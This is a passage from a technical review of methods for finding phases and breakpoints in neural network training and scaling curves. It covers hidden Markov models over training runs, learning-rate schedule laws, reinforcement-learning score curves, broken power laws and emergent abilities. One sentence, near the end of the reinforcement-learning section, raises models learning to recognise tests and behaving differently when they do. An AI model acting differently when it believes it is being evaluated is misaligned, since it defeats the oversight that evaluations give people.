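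By contrast, all 40 runs of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, followed one path. To test whether the task explained the difference, Hu and colleagues changed the networks. They removed two stabilising features from the image classifier: batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The map then had two branches. The 29 runs that took the faster branch reached the target accuracy after 3,530 steps on average, and the 12 that took the slower branch needed 7,260. (At least one run took both.) They also added a similar normalisation to the arithmetic model and cut its batch size from 2,048 examples to 256. It then learned about 30 times faster, and its map no longer forked. The effect of the random seed therefore also depends on the network's design and training settings.

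Such forks can be invisible in the loss curve. In the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints, the average weight first moved one way in two runs and the other way in three, then ended up at about the same value in all five. The loss fell at roughly the same rate throughout.

Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and if runs that spend more time in it tend to converge more slowly. To test the second condition, they computed the share of each run's checkpoints in each state and used those shares in a linear regression to predict when the run reached the target accuracy.

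| Training set-up | Forks | R² of the regression | States, using 14 statistics | States, using the L2 norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.98 | 6 | 15 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | No | 0.51 | 3 | 5 |
| Sparse parities (a rule about 3 of 40 bits) | Yes | 0.96 | 6 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 0.09 | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | Yes | 0.91 | 5 | 15 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | No | 0.05 | 6 | 11 |

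The high R² values are less impressive than they look because the shares cover the whole run, so a run that converges late will almost automatically have spent more of its checkpoints in the early states. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the regression isn't a forecast.

Their test for a detour also relies on a positive regression coefficient, but the sign means little. The shares always add up to 1, so adding the same number to every coefficient changes every prediction equally, and the regression's constant term can cancel the change. Only the differences between coefficients are meaningful. In sparse parities, the detour state has a coefficient of 0.77, lower than those of the states just before it (0.98) and after it (1.13). The forks and the convergence times along each branch are better evidence that some seeds take a slower route. They don't show that the detour causes the delay,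 because the changes that removed the forks altered the whole training process.

### Fifty language-model runs

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained nine new versions of each model with different seeds and included the original, giving ten runs per size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints.

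Across runs, scores on the tests that the models could learn began to improve at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, about when induction heads form. The amount of linguistic information that could be read from the models' internals rose quickly until about step 10,000. But the models did not converge on the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, perhaps because all the models began with the same wrong answers, and then settled at about 0.5.

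For each size they fitted a hidden Markov model with five states. Most runs passed through the states in order, at these steps (in thousands):

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
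| 410 million, without two outliers | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The paper's text puts the second and third changes before step 10,000, which is inconsistent with these figures. The dates are consistent up to 160 million parameters. At 410 million they vary widely, even without the outliers, so it is risky to assume that much larger models share these dates.

The two outliers are the 410-million-parameter runs with seeds 3 and 4. Their loss spiked and their test scores dropped suddenly. On the map, they entered the third state early, skipped the fourth, and jumped to the fifth and then back to the first. If one run in five fails like this, a team that trains three models has about a 51% chance of seeing no failures.

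Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the outliers left the usual path long before their scores fell. This doesn't yet provide an early warning, because reliably predicting a run's final score took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The prediction is also weaker than it seems. With five shares that add up to a constant and only ten seeds, a regression on random numbers would have an average R² of 0.44. The values for the four smaller sizes were 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03. At 410 million parameters R² was 0.99, but seed 4 did so badly that a model that only distinguished it from the other nine would reach about 0.90. The same caution applies to a more interesting result, that hidden Markov models fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter runs predicted the largest model's scores with an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.18 for the one fitted to the 14-million-parameter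 runs.

### A steady drift, cut into states

Weight statistics often drift during training, and a hidden Markov model whose states have constant means will divide that drift into separate states. Suppose one statistic rises in a straight line across 154 checkpoints with almost no noise. Dividing the rise into K equal segments reduces the standard deviation within each segment to 1/K of the original, which lowers −2·ln L by about 2 × 154 × ln K. The K-state model has K² + 2K − 1 parameters, and each adds ln 154, or about 5, to the BIC. The transitions between states add a smaller amount. The BIC is then lowest at five states, even though the rise has no distinct phases.

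Fitting ten such runs together and selecting by BIC would give about a dozen states. This may explain why Hu and colleagues' models of the L2 norm alone needed ten or more states in five of six set-ups. Adding statistics lowers the number of states selected, because each state then needs many more parameters. With 14 statistics and an unrestricted covariance matrix, each state has 119 mean and covariance parameters, compared with two for a single statistic. The number of states therefore depends on how much the researchers measured as well as on what happened in training.

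For the smallest PolyPythias models, the hidden-state model seems to have divided gradual drift into separate states. After the first change at step 5,000, the remaining four states are nearly equal in length, lasting 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. The same may have happened in the CIFAR-100 map, since both norms rise at every transition and Hu and colleagues describe the learning as smooth.

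Across the slices, the errors form the same sawtooth as in the earlier step fit, so they are far from independent. Testing on held-out runs doesn't catch this, because those runs drift in the same way. A model that allows a trend or a dependence on the previous checkpoint within each state would be a better test, and Hu and colleagues suggest such a model for future work. Until then, the number of states is best treated as a choice of how finely to divide training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes this approach. It kept the five states selected by both AIC and BIC fixed while comparing different orderings of the training data.

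Forks are harder to explain as drift, because runs that all drifted the same way would follow one path. But the number of branches may still be arbitrary. The three drops in the L2 norm on the arithmetic task could reflect three distinct kinds of run or a continuous range divided into three.

The assumption of fixed transition probabilities fails. If a state has the same chance of ending at every step, the standard deviation of its duration is about as large as the mean. The second state of the 14-million-parameter models lasted 33,000 steps on average, but the reported variation in its start and end implies a standard deviation of at most about 4,200 steps. The checkpoints are also unevenly spaced, with gaps that double up to step 512 and then stay near 1,000 steps, so a fixed transition probability per checkpoint doesn't give a fixed probability per step. The faulty assumption probably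 does little harm to the assignment of checkpoints to states, which relies mostly on the statistics, but it would make the model poor at forecasting when the next change will happen.

The assumption that all runs share one set of states is most doubtful for the outliers. Their return to the first state doesn't necessarily mean that their weights went back to where they started. With only five states available, the collapse may be assigned to the first state only because the other four fit it worse. Refitting the model with a sixth state would be a simple check.

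### Stages from the geometry of the loss

Another way to divide a run is by the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how many ways the parameters can change without making the loss much worse. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. At a local minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher than at the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the LLC (the exact formula has an additional logarithmic factor).

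With one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC, λ, is the exponent, 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so for small ε the range is longer, 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A steeper loss such as 100w² makes the range ten times shorter than w² does but leaves the exponent at 1/2, so the LLC doesn't measure curvature. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The LLC is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, with each ordinary parameter counting as one half.

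Nobody can compute this volume directly for a language model. The estimator starts at the checkpoint w* and takes random steps that favour low loss, while a pull of adjustable strength keeps them near w*. It then computes

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*),

where n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. For a loss of w² and a weak pull, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), which gives the correct answer of 1/2.

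Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They smoothed the resulting curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. If a measurement rises from one plateau to another, this method treats the rise as a stage, while a hidden Markov model tends to treat the plateaus as states and switch between them during the rise. The two methods can therefore place boundaries at different points in the same run without either being wrong.

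| Steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and longer contexts became more useful |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

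Hoogland and colleagues looked for these changes after they had drawn the boundaries, which makes a match easier to find. Some matches are still precise. Removing the information about word position had almost no effect on the loss until the boundary at step 900, when it began to raise it. Other changes cross the boundaries. The parts of the induction mechanism started to connect during the second stage, before any effect on attention patterns or outputs was measurable.

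The first four stages appeared in all five seeds, while the last stage split further in three. The stage boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the cutoff for a plateau, and whether the slope is measured against training time or its logarithm.

The method also has a theoretical gap, because the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimates were stable when the pull towards w* was strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues say that nobody has explained why the method works away from a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull "ad-hoc" and proposes a related volume measure that doesn't need it and takes only a few samples. The LLC estimates for the two-layer model, by comparison, took about 200 hours on a high-end graphics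 processor.

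## Breaks caused by changes in the training process

Repeated runs can separate the effects of the training recipe from chance, but a recipe often includes changes partway through, and some of these look just like a sudden gain in ability on the loss curve. The most common is a cut in the learning rate (the size of each update) near the end of a run. The loss then falls quickly, and a detector that assumes a constant training process reports a breakpoint at a change the developers had planned before the run began.

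Many recent models are trained with something like a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises to a peak, stays there for most of the run, and then falls. The loss curve bends sharply downwards where the decay begins. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, used this schedule to train a 400-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens. Their learning rate rose from zero to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,160 steps and fell to a tenth of the peak during the decay. Of the decay lengths they tried, about 6,000 of the run's 24,000 steps worked best.

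Lowering the learning rate can reduce the loss even if the model has nothing more to learn. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its loss is ½hθ². Each training step estimates the slope of the loss and subtracts η times that estimate from θ, where η is the learning rate. The estimate contains random noise with variance σ² because each batch of text is only a sample. If η is constant, θ keeps bouncing around the minimum, and for small η the average loss stays at about ησ²/4. Halving the learning rate halves this remaining loss.

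### Putting the schedule into the curve

If analysts know the schedule, they can include its effect in the model of normal progress. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, propose this formula for the loss at step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates up to step s, so it measures roughly how far the model has moved. S₂ measures how much the developers have cut the rate, and how long ago. It is the sum of m₁, m₂ and so on up to m_s, where

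m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i).

Each cut in the learning rate adds to m, and the addition then fades by a factor λ at every step. L₀, A, C and α are fitted constants. If the learning rate never changes, S₂ is zero and the loss follows an ordinary power law in the number of steps.

The fading term accounts for the delay in the loss's response to learning rate changes. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the learning rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate started rising. They set λ to 0.999 in their experiments, so a single cut reaches 63% of its eventual effect after 1,000 steps. A breakpoint estimated from the loss will therefore tend to come later than the change that caused it.

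They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million parameters, one at a constant learning rate and one with a rate that fell along a cosine curve. The result was

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂.

The formula predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules it had not been fitted to, with a mean error of about 0.2%. One schedule was warmup-stable-decay, and another raised and lowered the learning rate several times. Raising the rate makes S₂ fall, so the formula also predicts the temporary rise in loss that follows, which an analyst could otherwise mistake for lost ability.

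Luo and colleagues found that the benefit of a learning-rate cut levels off more slowly than Tissue's formula implies. In one experiment, they dropped the rate abruptly from 0.0003 to 0.00009, and over the following steps the loss fell to about 0.09 below that of a constant-rate run with the same total learning rate. Under the formula, this gap should approach its limit exponentially, but it kept growing slowly for much longer, more like a power law. The one-parameter model may explain this. The bouncing dies down exponentially in any one direction, quickly where the loss curves strongly and slowly where it is nearly flat, and a sum of many such decays can have a long tail.

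Their multi-power law replaces the last term accordingly:

L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B·Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k)·[1 − (C·η_k^(−γ)·S_k + 1)^(−β)].

The sum runs over all steps k up to t. S_W is the total learning rate during warmup, S₁ is the total since then, and S_k is the total from step k to step t. The expression in square brackets starts near 0 just after a cut and rises towards 1, so each cut eventually lowers the loss by B times its size. The law has seven fitted constants, compared with four in Tissue's (not counting λ).

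Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to three runs per model size. Two runs lasted 24,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, and the third lasted 16,000 steps with one abrupt cut in the learning rate. They then predicted runs with other schedules, some of them three times as long.

| Parameters | Mean error in loss, Tissue's law | Mean error in loss, multi-power law |
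|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The extra constants can't explain the better results, because the test runs weren't used in the fit. But both laws' errors are still several times larger than the natural noise. When Luo and colleagues repeated a run of the smallest model with three random seeds, the losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.001. They also report larger deviations for long runs and high peak learning rates.

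### Removing a false break

Suppose a run keeps the learning rate at 0.0002 until step 40,000 and then lowers it linearly to zero at step 50,000. The losses below come from Tissue's fitted formula, with made-up noise of about 0.001. The last two rows give the difference between the observed and predicted loss, in thousandths. The first prediction assumes the learning rate stayed constant, while the second uses the real schedule.

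| Step (thousands) | 30 | 32.5 | 35 | 37.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 45 | 47.5 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (×10⁻⁴) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss | 2.789 | 2.781 | 2.774 | 2.771 | 2.764 | 2.748 | 2.723 | 2.704 | 2.683 |
| Residual, constant rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −12 | −33 | −48 | −66 |
| Residual, real schedule | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

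With a noise standard deviation of 0.001, the level-shift test gives a maximum statistic of 4,418 on the first set of residuals, far above the 5% threshold of about 7.5 for a search over eight possible dates. The estimated break comes after step 42,500, when the decay was already a quarter complete. On the second set, the maximum is 2.6, so the test detects no break.

The first analysis would also greatly exaggerate the speedup in progress. By the same formula, a run at a constant learning rate would need about 216,000 steps to reach the loss this run reached at 50,000.

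Since the formula generated these losses, the example can't show that the formula would work as well on a real run. A mean error of 0.2% is about 0.005 on a loss of 2.7, or five times the noise assumed here. If the predictions were off by that much more in the last four checkpoints than in the first five, the statistic would be about 56, which would again look like a clear break. The threshold should therefore come from the law's errors on other runs with known schedules and uneventful training. The constants should also come from other runs, because if an analyst estimates C from the run being tested, a real improvement during the decay makes C larger and disappears from the residuals.

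Subtracting a fixed percentage would be easier, but Tissue and colleagues found that the drop in loss grows with model size and the length of the decay. In the example, the decay lowers the final loss by 2.4%. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) measured an almost constant improvement of 2.45% in a different kind of language model and concluded that researchers could add the factor afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) added Tissue and colleagues' S₂ term to a law for models trained on text and images. It used a λ of 0.996, so a cut in the learning rate takes effect about four times as fast as with 0.999. It found that the benefit grew with model size for text but not for image captions, so a correction that is right for one score may leave a false break in another.

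### New data partway through

Developers also change the training data. They may end training on a smaller, cleaner selection of text, or continue training a finished model on a specialised subject. Either change violates the assumption that every point on the training curve measures performance on the same kind of data.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.8 on web pages and 1.5 on computer code, which is easier to predict. If developers raise the share of code in the training data from 10% to 30%, the average training loss immediately drops from 2.67 to 2.41, even though the model hasn't changed.

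The usual remedy is to score all checkpoints on one fixed set of text that the model doesn't train on. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) evaluated checkpoints at every 5% of training on the same 493 million tokens, and recommends this approach for runs whose data changes late in training. A fixed set removes the immediate jump in the example above, but the loss curve may still bend afterwards because the model is now learning from different text.

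One can also keep the model fixed while the data change, as Titsias and colleagues do with a frozen checkpoint, so that a shift in its scores points to the data and not to learning. They tested this on small image classifiers, switching the task without warning, for instance from telling 0 from 1 to telling 2 from 3. Accuracy was the share of all real and reported changes that matched to within five steps. On the digit-pair task, with ten images per step, the method scored 100%, while a simpler test that compared successive predictions without a frozen checkpoint scored 35%. The 100% score somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Titsias and colleagues also used this task to choose the window length and the false-alarm limit. On a harder task, which scrambled the pixels differently each time, the method scored 77% with ten images per step and 100% with twenty. It is unlikely to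 be as accurate for a language model whose data mixture shifts by a few percentage points.

When the data and the learning rate change together, the analyst needs to know what the loss would have been if only one had changed. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) calculates this with Tissue's formula, carrying S₁ and S₂ over from the first stage of training into the second. This gives the loss curve the model would have followed on the old data under the new schedule. The difference between that curve and the actual loss is the effect of the new data.

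Continued training often begins by raising the learning rate again, which can easily change the loss more than the switch to new data does. Tissue and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the learning rate had a far larger effect. A rise in loss at the start of a new stage is therefore poor evidence that the new text is harming the model.

### Spikes and changing noise

Sometimes the loss shoots up without any planned change to training and then comes back down. These loss spikes violate the assumption of normally distributed noise, under which very large errors almost never happen. A segmentation algorithm can treat a spike as a short separate segment, which requires two breaks. With 1,000 points, the BIC penalty for two breaks is 27.6, so a single reading more than about 5.3 noise standard deviations above its neighbours is enough to create both.

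Requiring a minimum segment length prevents this for very short spikes. Another option is the Huber loss, which squares small errors as usual but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Tissue and Luo both used it to fit their laws. An analyst should still look at the spikes, because some do lasting damage. In the two failed PolyPythias runs, test scores fell when the loss spiked. The analyst can check whether the loss returns to its earlier curve.

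Developers who see a spike may also restart from an earlier checkpoint. The log then contains two versions of the same stretch of training. An analyst who joins them in the order they were recorded will see a jump at the restart. The analyst should instead follow the sequence of checkpoints that led to the final model.

The ordinary noise in the loss also changes during a run. In the one-parameter model, both the fluctuations in the loss and the average leftover loss shrink in proportion to the learning rate, so a schedule that lowers the rate tenfold would make the fluctuations a tenth as large.

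The drop in noise during the decay phase violates the assumption of constant variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the first half of a run and 0.5 in the second half, when the learning rate decays. A test that uses the average variance for the whole run makes chance differences in the first half look almost twice as significant as they are. In the second half, the test only detects real shifts about 2.9 times as large as those it could detect with the correct variance.

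Repeated runs provide a better basis for comparison. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calculates how much the loss varies between random seeds at each point of training, relative to its mean. After suitable rescaling, the loss curves of well-tuned models of different sizes nearly coincide, and the remaining differences are mostly no larger than the variation between seeds. A new run that departs from the shared curve by more than this probably has a training problem. *Scaling with Collapse* uses such departures as a warning, though its first few checkpoints didn't match, probably because the runs spent different shares of training on warmup.

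### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, which usually follows training on text chosen by the developers, the model produces its own training data. It writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers, so the data change at every step and the assumption of a fixed data source fails throughout the run.

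*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies how scores rise during reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and the largest run took 100,000.

Their recipe also changes which problems the model trains on. Each update leaves out problems that the model always or never solves, because the answers all get the same score and there is nothing to learn from comparing them. The recipe permanently removes a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. The training problems therefore get harder as the model gets better, so the training score could stay flat while ability rises. To avoid this, Khatri and colleagues measured progress every 100 steps on 1,000 separate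 problems, with 16 answers to each.

They fitted the share of correct answers R with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This smooth curve includes a steep stretch in the middle, so explaining that stretch doesn't require a breakpoint.

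The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises fast and almost linearly. This amounts to placing a breakpoint by hand. Leaving out the early data made little difference in the largest run, where the estimated ceiling was 0.645 either way.

The choice of curve mattered much more. A power law fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave an estimated ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, and starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 for both starting points, and the actual scores levelled off near 0.65.

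To test the sigmoid's forecasts, Khatri and colleagues fitted the early part of each run and compared the extrapolated curve with the rest. It matched closely. But their published values for B and C_mid imply that most of the improvement had already happened when each forecast began:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked up to (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain at start of forecast | At end |
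|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

In the 100,000-hour run, the second half added less than 5% of the gain, or at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting no further improvement would have been almost as accurate. The result is good evidence that the run stayed stable and that the ceiling estimate was about right, but weaker evidence that researchers can forecast a run from its first, steep part.

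Ceilings varied by up to ±0.015 across three runs of the same training recipe, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences within 0.02 as noise. Each measurement uses 16,000 answers, so its sampling error is only about 0.004. The scatter around one run's curve is therefore a poor estimate of how much another run would differ.

All of this applies only to stable runs, and many runs became unstable. The baseline recipe deteriorated after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one based on DeepSeek's published method deteriorated after 6,000. Instability often came with a rise in the share of answers cut off for exceeding the length limit. With the standard batch size, training typically became unstable once this share reached 10–15%, while the share stayed below 5% for most of the successful runs on the smaller model. Plotting this share next to the score may give earlier warning than searching the score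 for breaks. Under another training method, some runs collapsed suddenly midway. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Scout, and the researchers found no bug that explained the problem.

Each sigmoid also describes only one set of training choices. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and longer answers raised it from 0.610 to 0.645 in another. If developers made either change partway through a run, the score would leave its old curve and approach a new ceiling. That would be a real breakpoint with a known cause, and the analyst should fit the data before and after it separately.

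Later work has had trouble estimating the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) starts from the same sigmoid, but its runs were too short to estimate A reliably, so it fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a sigmoid and a logarithmic curve to the training of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and both described the observed scores well.

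That is what one would expect from the middle of a sigmoid. With B at 1.7, as in Khatri's largest run, a straight line through the midpoint differs from the sigmoid by at most 3% of the total gain as compute grows from half of C_mid to twice C_mid. If the total gain is 0.4, the difference is at most 0.012, which is less than the variation between runs. At higher compute the two forecasts diverge, because the sigmoid levels off while the line keeps rising and eventually passes 100%. A team that trusts the line would therefore see a slowdown as a break, even though the sigmoid predicts it.

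The choice of score can also create breaks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the average reward per attempt didn't rise smoothly with compute, but a version of the Elo rating (the system that ranks chess players) rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The study reports reliable forecasts with this rating for up to a hundred times as much compute.

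If a model gets better at recognising tests during training, and behaves differently when it recognises one, the same test measures different things at different checkpoints.

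## Scores that jump as models grow: broken power laws

Before training a much larger model, developers usually train several small ones, plot their scores against model size, data or compute, and extend the curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that this method fails for some abilities. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so its appearance could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Each point on such a plot usually comes from a separate training run, whereas the breaks in BERT's training occurred within one run.

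The usual curve for this purpose is a power law,

y = a + b·x^(−c),

where y is the error or loss and x is the scale. The constant a is the error that would remain at infinite scale, and c sets how fast the rest shrinks. If c is 0.3, a tenfold increase in x halves the part of the error above a. With a subtracted, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −c. A single straight line can't describe a test on which small models guess at random and larger ones improve quickly.

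Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws into one smooth curve:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i).

The product has one factor for each break. Well below the scale d_i, that factor is close to 1. Well above d_i, it is close to (x/d_i)^(−c_i), so the slope on logarithmic axes changes by −c_i. A positive c_i makes the error fall faster, and a negative one makes it fall more slowly or rise. f_i sets the width of the bend. As f_i shrinks towards zero, the curve becomes the hinged line of segmented regression, drawn on logarithmic axes. If the smallest models guess at random, c₀ is 0 and b is the error from guessing minus a. Each break adds three constants to the original three, so a curve with two breaks has nine constants.

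### Tests against simpler curves

The formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a close fit is no evidence for it. They therefore fitted it to the smaller scales in each data set and checked its forecasts at the larger ones. They compared it with a pure power law, a power law with a floor, a shifted power law, and a curve that starts flat before bending into a power law. Their formula gave the best forecast for 69% of 72 image-classification curves, and the flat-start curve was next, with the best forecast for 14%. Across 20 language curves, their formula was best for 75%, and none of the others was best for more than 10%.

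Counting wins doesn't show how large the forecast errors are. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on these and other data. The table gives the typical forecast error, roughly in per cent. The last column is the paper's own method, discussed further below.

| Data | Power law with floor | Flat-start curve | Broken power law | Bayesian method |
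|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 8.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Language tasks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| ColPret (192 language-model curves) | 5.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Double descent | 11.4 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

(The 5.5 excludes a few failed fits.) On images the broken power law barely beats the flat-start curve, despite its many wins. Caballero and colleagues' own results help explain why. On five of the curves for Caltech101, a set of photographs, the broken power law missed by 15–21%, while a pure power law missed by 8–14%. The extra constants usually help, but sometimes they fit the curve to a wiggle at the end of the data, which then distorts the forecast. On ColPret the broken power law did worst of all five formulas. It has a clear advantage on double descent, where the error falls, rises and falls again as scale increases, because the other four formulas can't change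 direction.

### How close to the break?

In most of Caballero and colleagues' tests, the points used for fitting already lay around or next to the break. Forecasting beyond a known break is easier than predicting one that hasn't happened yet. They examined the harder problem with a small transformer learning to add four-digit numbers, varying the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaging each point over more than 1,000 random seeds. The error began to fall steeply at around 415 examples. The formula forecast the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the scale of the break.

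Noise explains part of that distance. When Caballero and colleagues generated noiseless data from the fitted curve, they still needed points up to at least 415. The formula shows why. This table gives the percentage by which the error (with a = 0) lies below the old power law near a break with c₁ = 2:

| Scale | 0.1·d | 0.5·d | 0.8·d | d | 2·d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth break, f = 1 | 17 | 56 | 69 | 75 | 89 |
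| Sharp break, f = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 2 | 13 | 75 |

A smooth break is already detectable in models a tenth of the size at which it occurs. For the sharp break, a model half that size deviates from the old trend by 0.02%, far less than the typical difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Training more small models would therefore barely help to predict the sharp break.

This gives the scale the experiments have to reach, but not how many points they need. Simple arithmetic suggests that the number of points matters less than their spread. Suppose the break is sharp, a is zero, each reading beyond the break has an independent measurement error of 5%, and the developer wants to forecast the error at ten times the largest scale measured so far.

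| Readings beyond the break | Typical error of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 2, spread over a factor of 1.5 in scale | a factor of 1.55 |
| 5, over the same range | a factor of 1.48 |
| 50, over the same range | 16% |
| 2, a factor of 10 apart | 12% |

Two measurements far apart are more useful than fifty close together. In the addition experiment, the largest data set was only 1.4 times the size of the 720-example set, so the forecast's success there is little evidence that forecasts would work over a factor of ten.

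Points before the break can still help if the break is smooth. Caballero and colleagues give examples of accurate forecasts made with only one point beyond the last break. They also fitted scores from seven sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and predicted those of the eighth, which was more than ten times larger. This worked on some tests, but on many others they found that scores varied too much between seeds for seven points to be enough. They conclude that no current method can forecast the curve past another sharp break if that break lies well beyond the largest model.

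### A band instead of a line

A fitted curve gives one forecast, even where the data allow several. If the error has been flat so far, it may have reached its floor or it may be about to drop. Lee and colleagues try to express this uncertainty as a probability distribution. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves. Some fell smoothly, some had one to three breaks between falling segments, and some fell, rose and fell again. They cut each curve at a random point and trained a transformer to predict the hidden part from the visible part. Given a real curve, the transformer returns probabilities for 1,000 ranges of values at each larger scale, which directly give a 90% band.

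The method had the lowest average error on all four groups of data in the table above. Its probabilities were generally closer to the observed frequencies than those of the other Bayesian methods, although one of those methods did better on images. The network's output also shows where its predictions are least certain, so a developer can use it to choose which scale to test next.

The bands have a serious limitation for predicting sudden gains. When Lee and colleagues prepared the training examples with several falling segments, they always made the cut in the last one, so no example had a falling curve that broke into a steeper fall after the cut. They chose this because allowing for unseen breaks would make the bands very wide and the forecasts poor. The network's forecasts can reflect uncertainty about whether a flat curve is about to fall, but once a curve is falling, they continue the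 trend. The 90% band therefore assumes that no new break will occur. Lee and colleagues also adjusted the artificial curves by hand to resemble real ones, so the bands may be less reliable for new kinds of curve.

### Jumps that come from the score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a different explanation for many jumps. The model may improve smoothly, while the way it is scored makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the score is p¹⁰.

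| Accuracy per token | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
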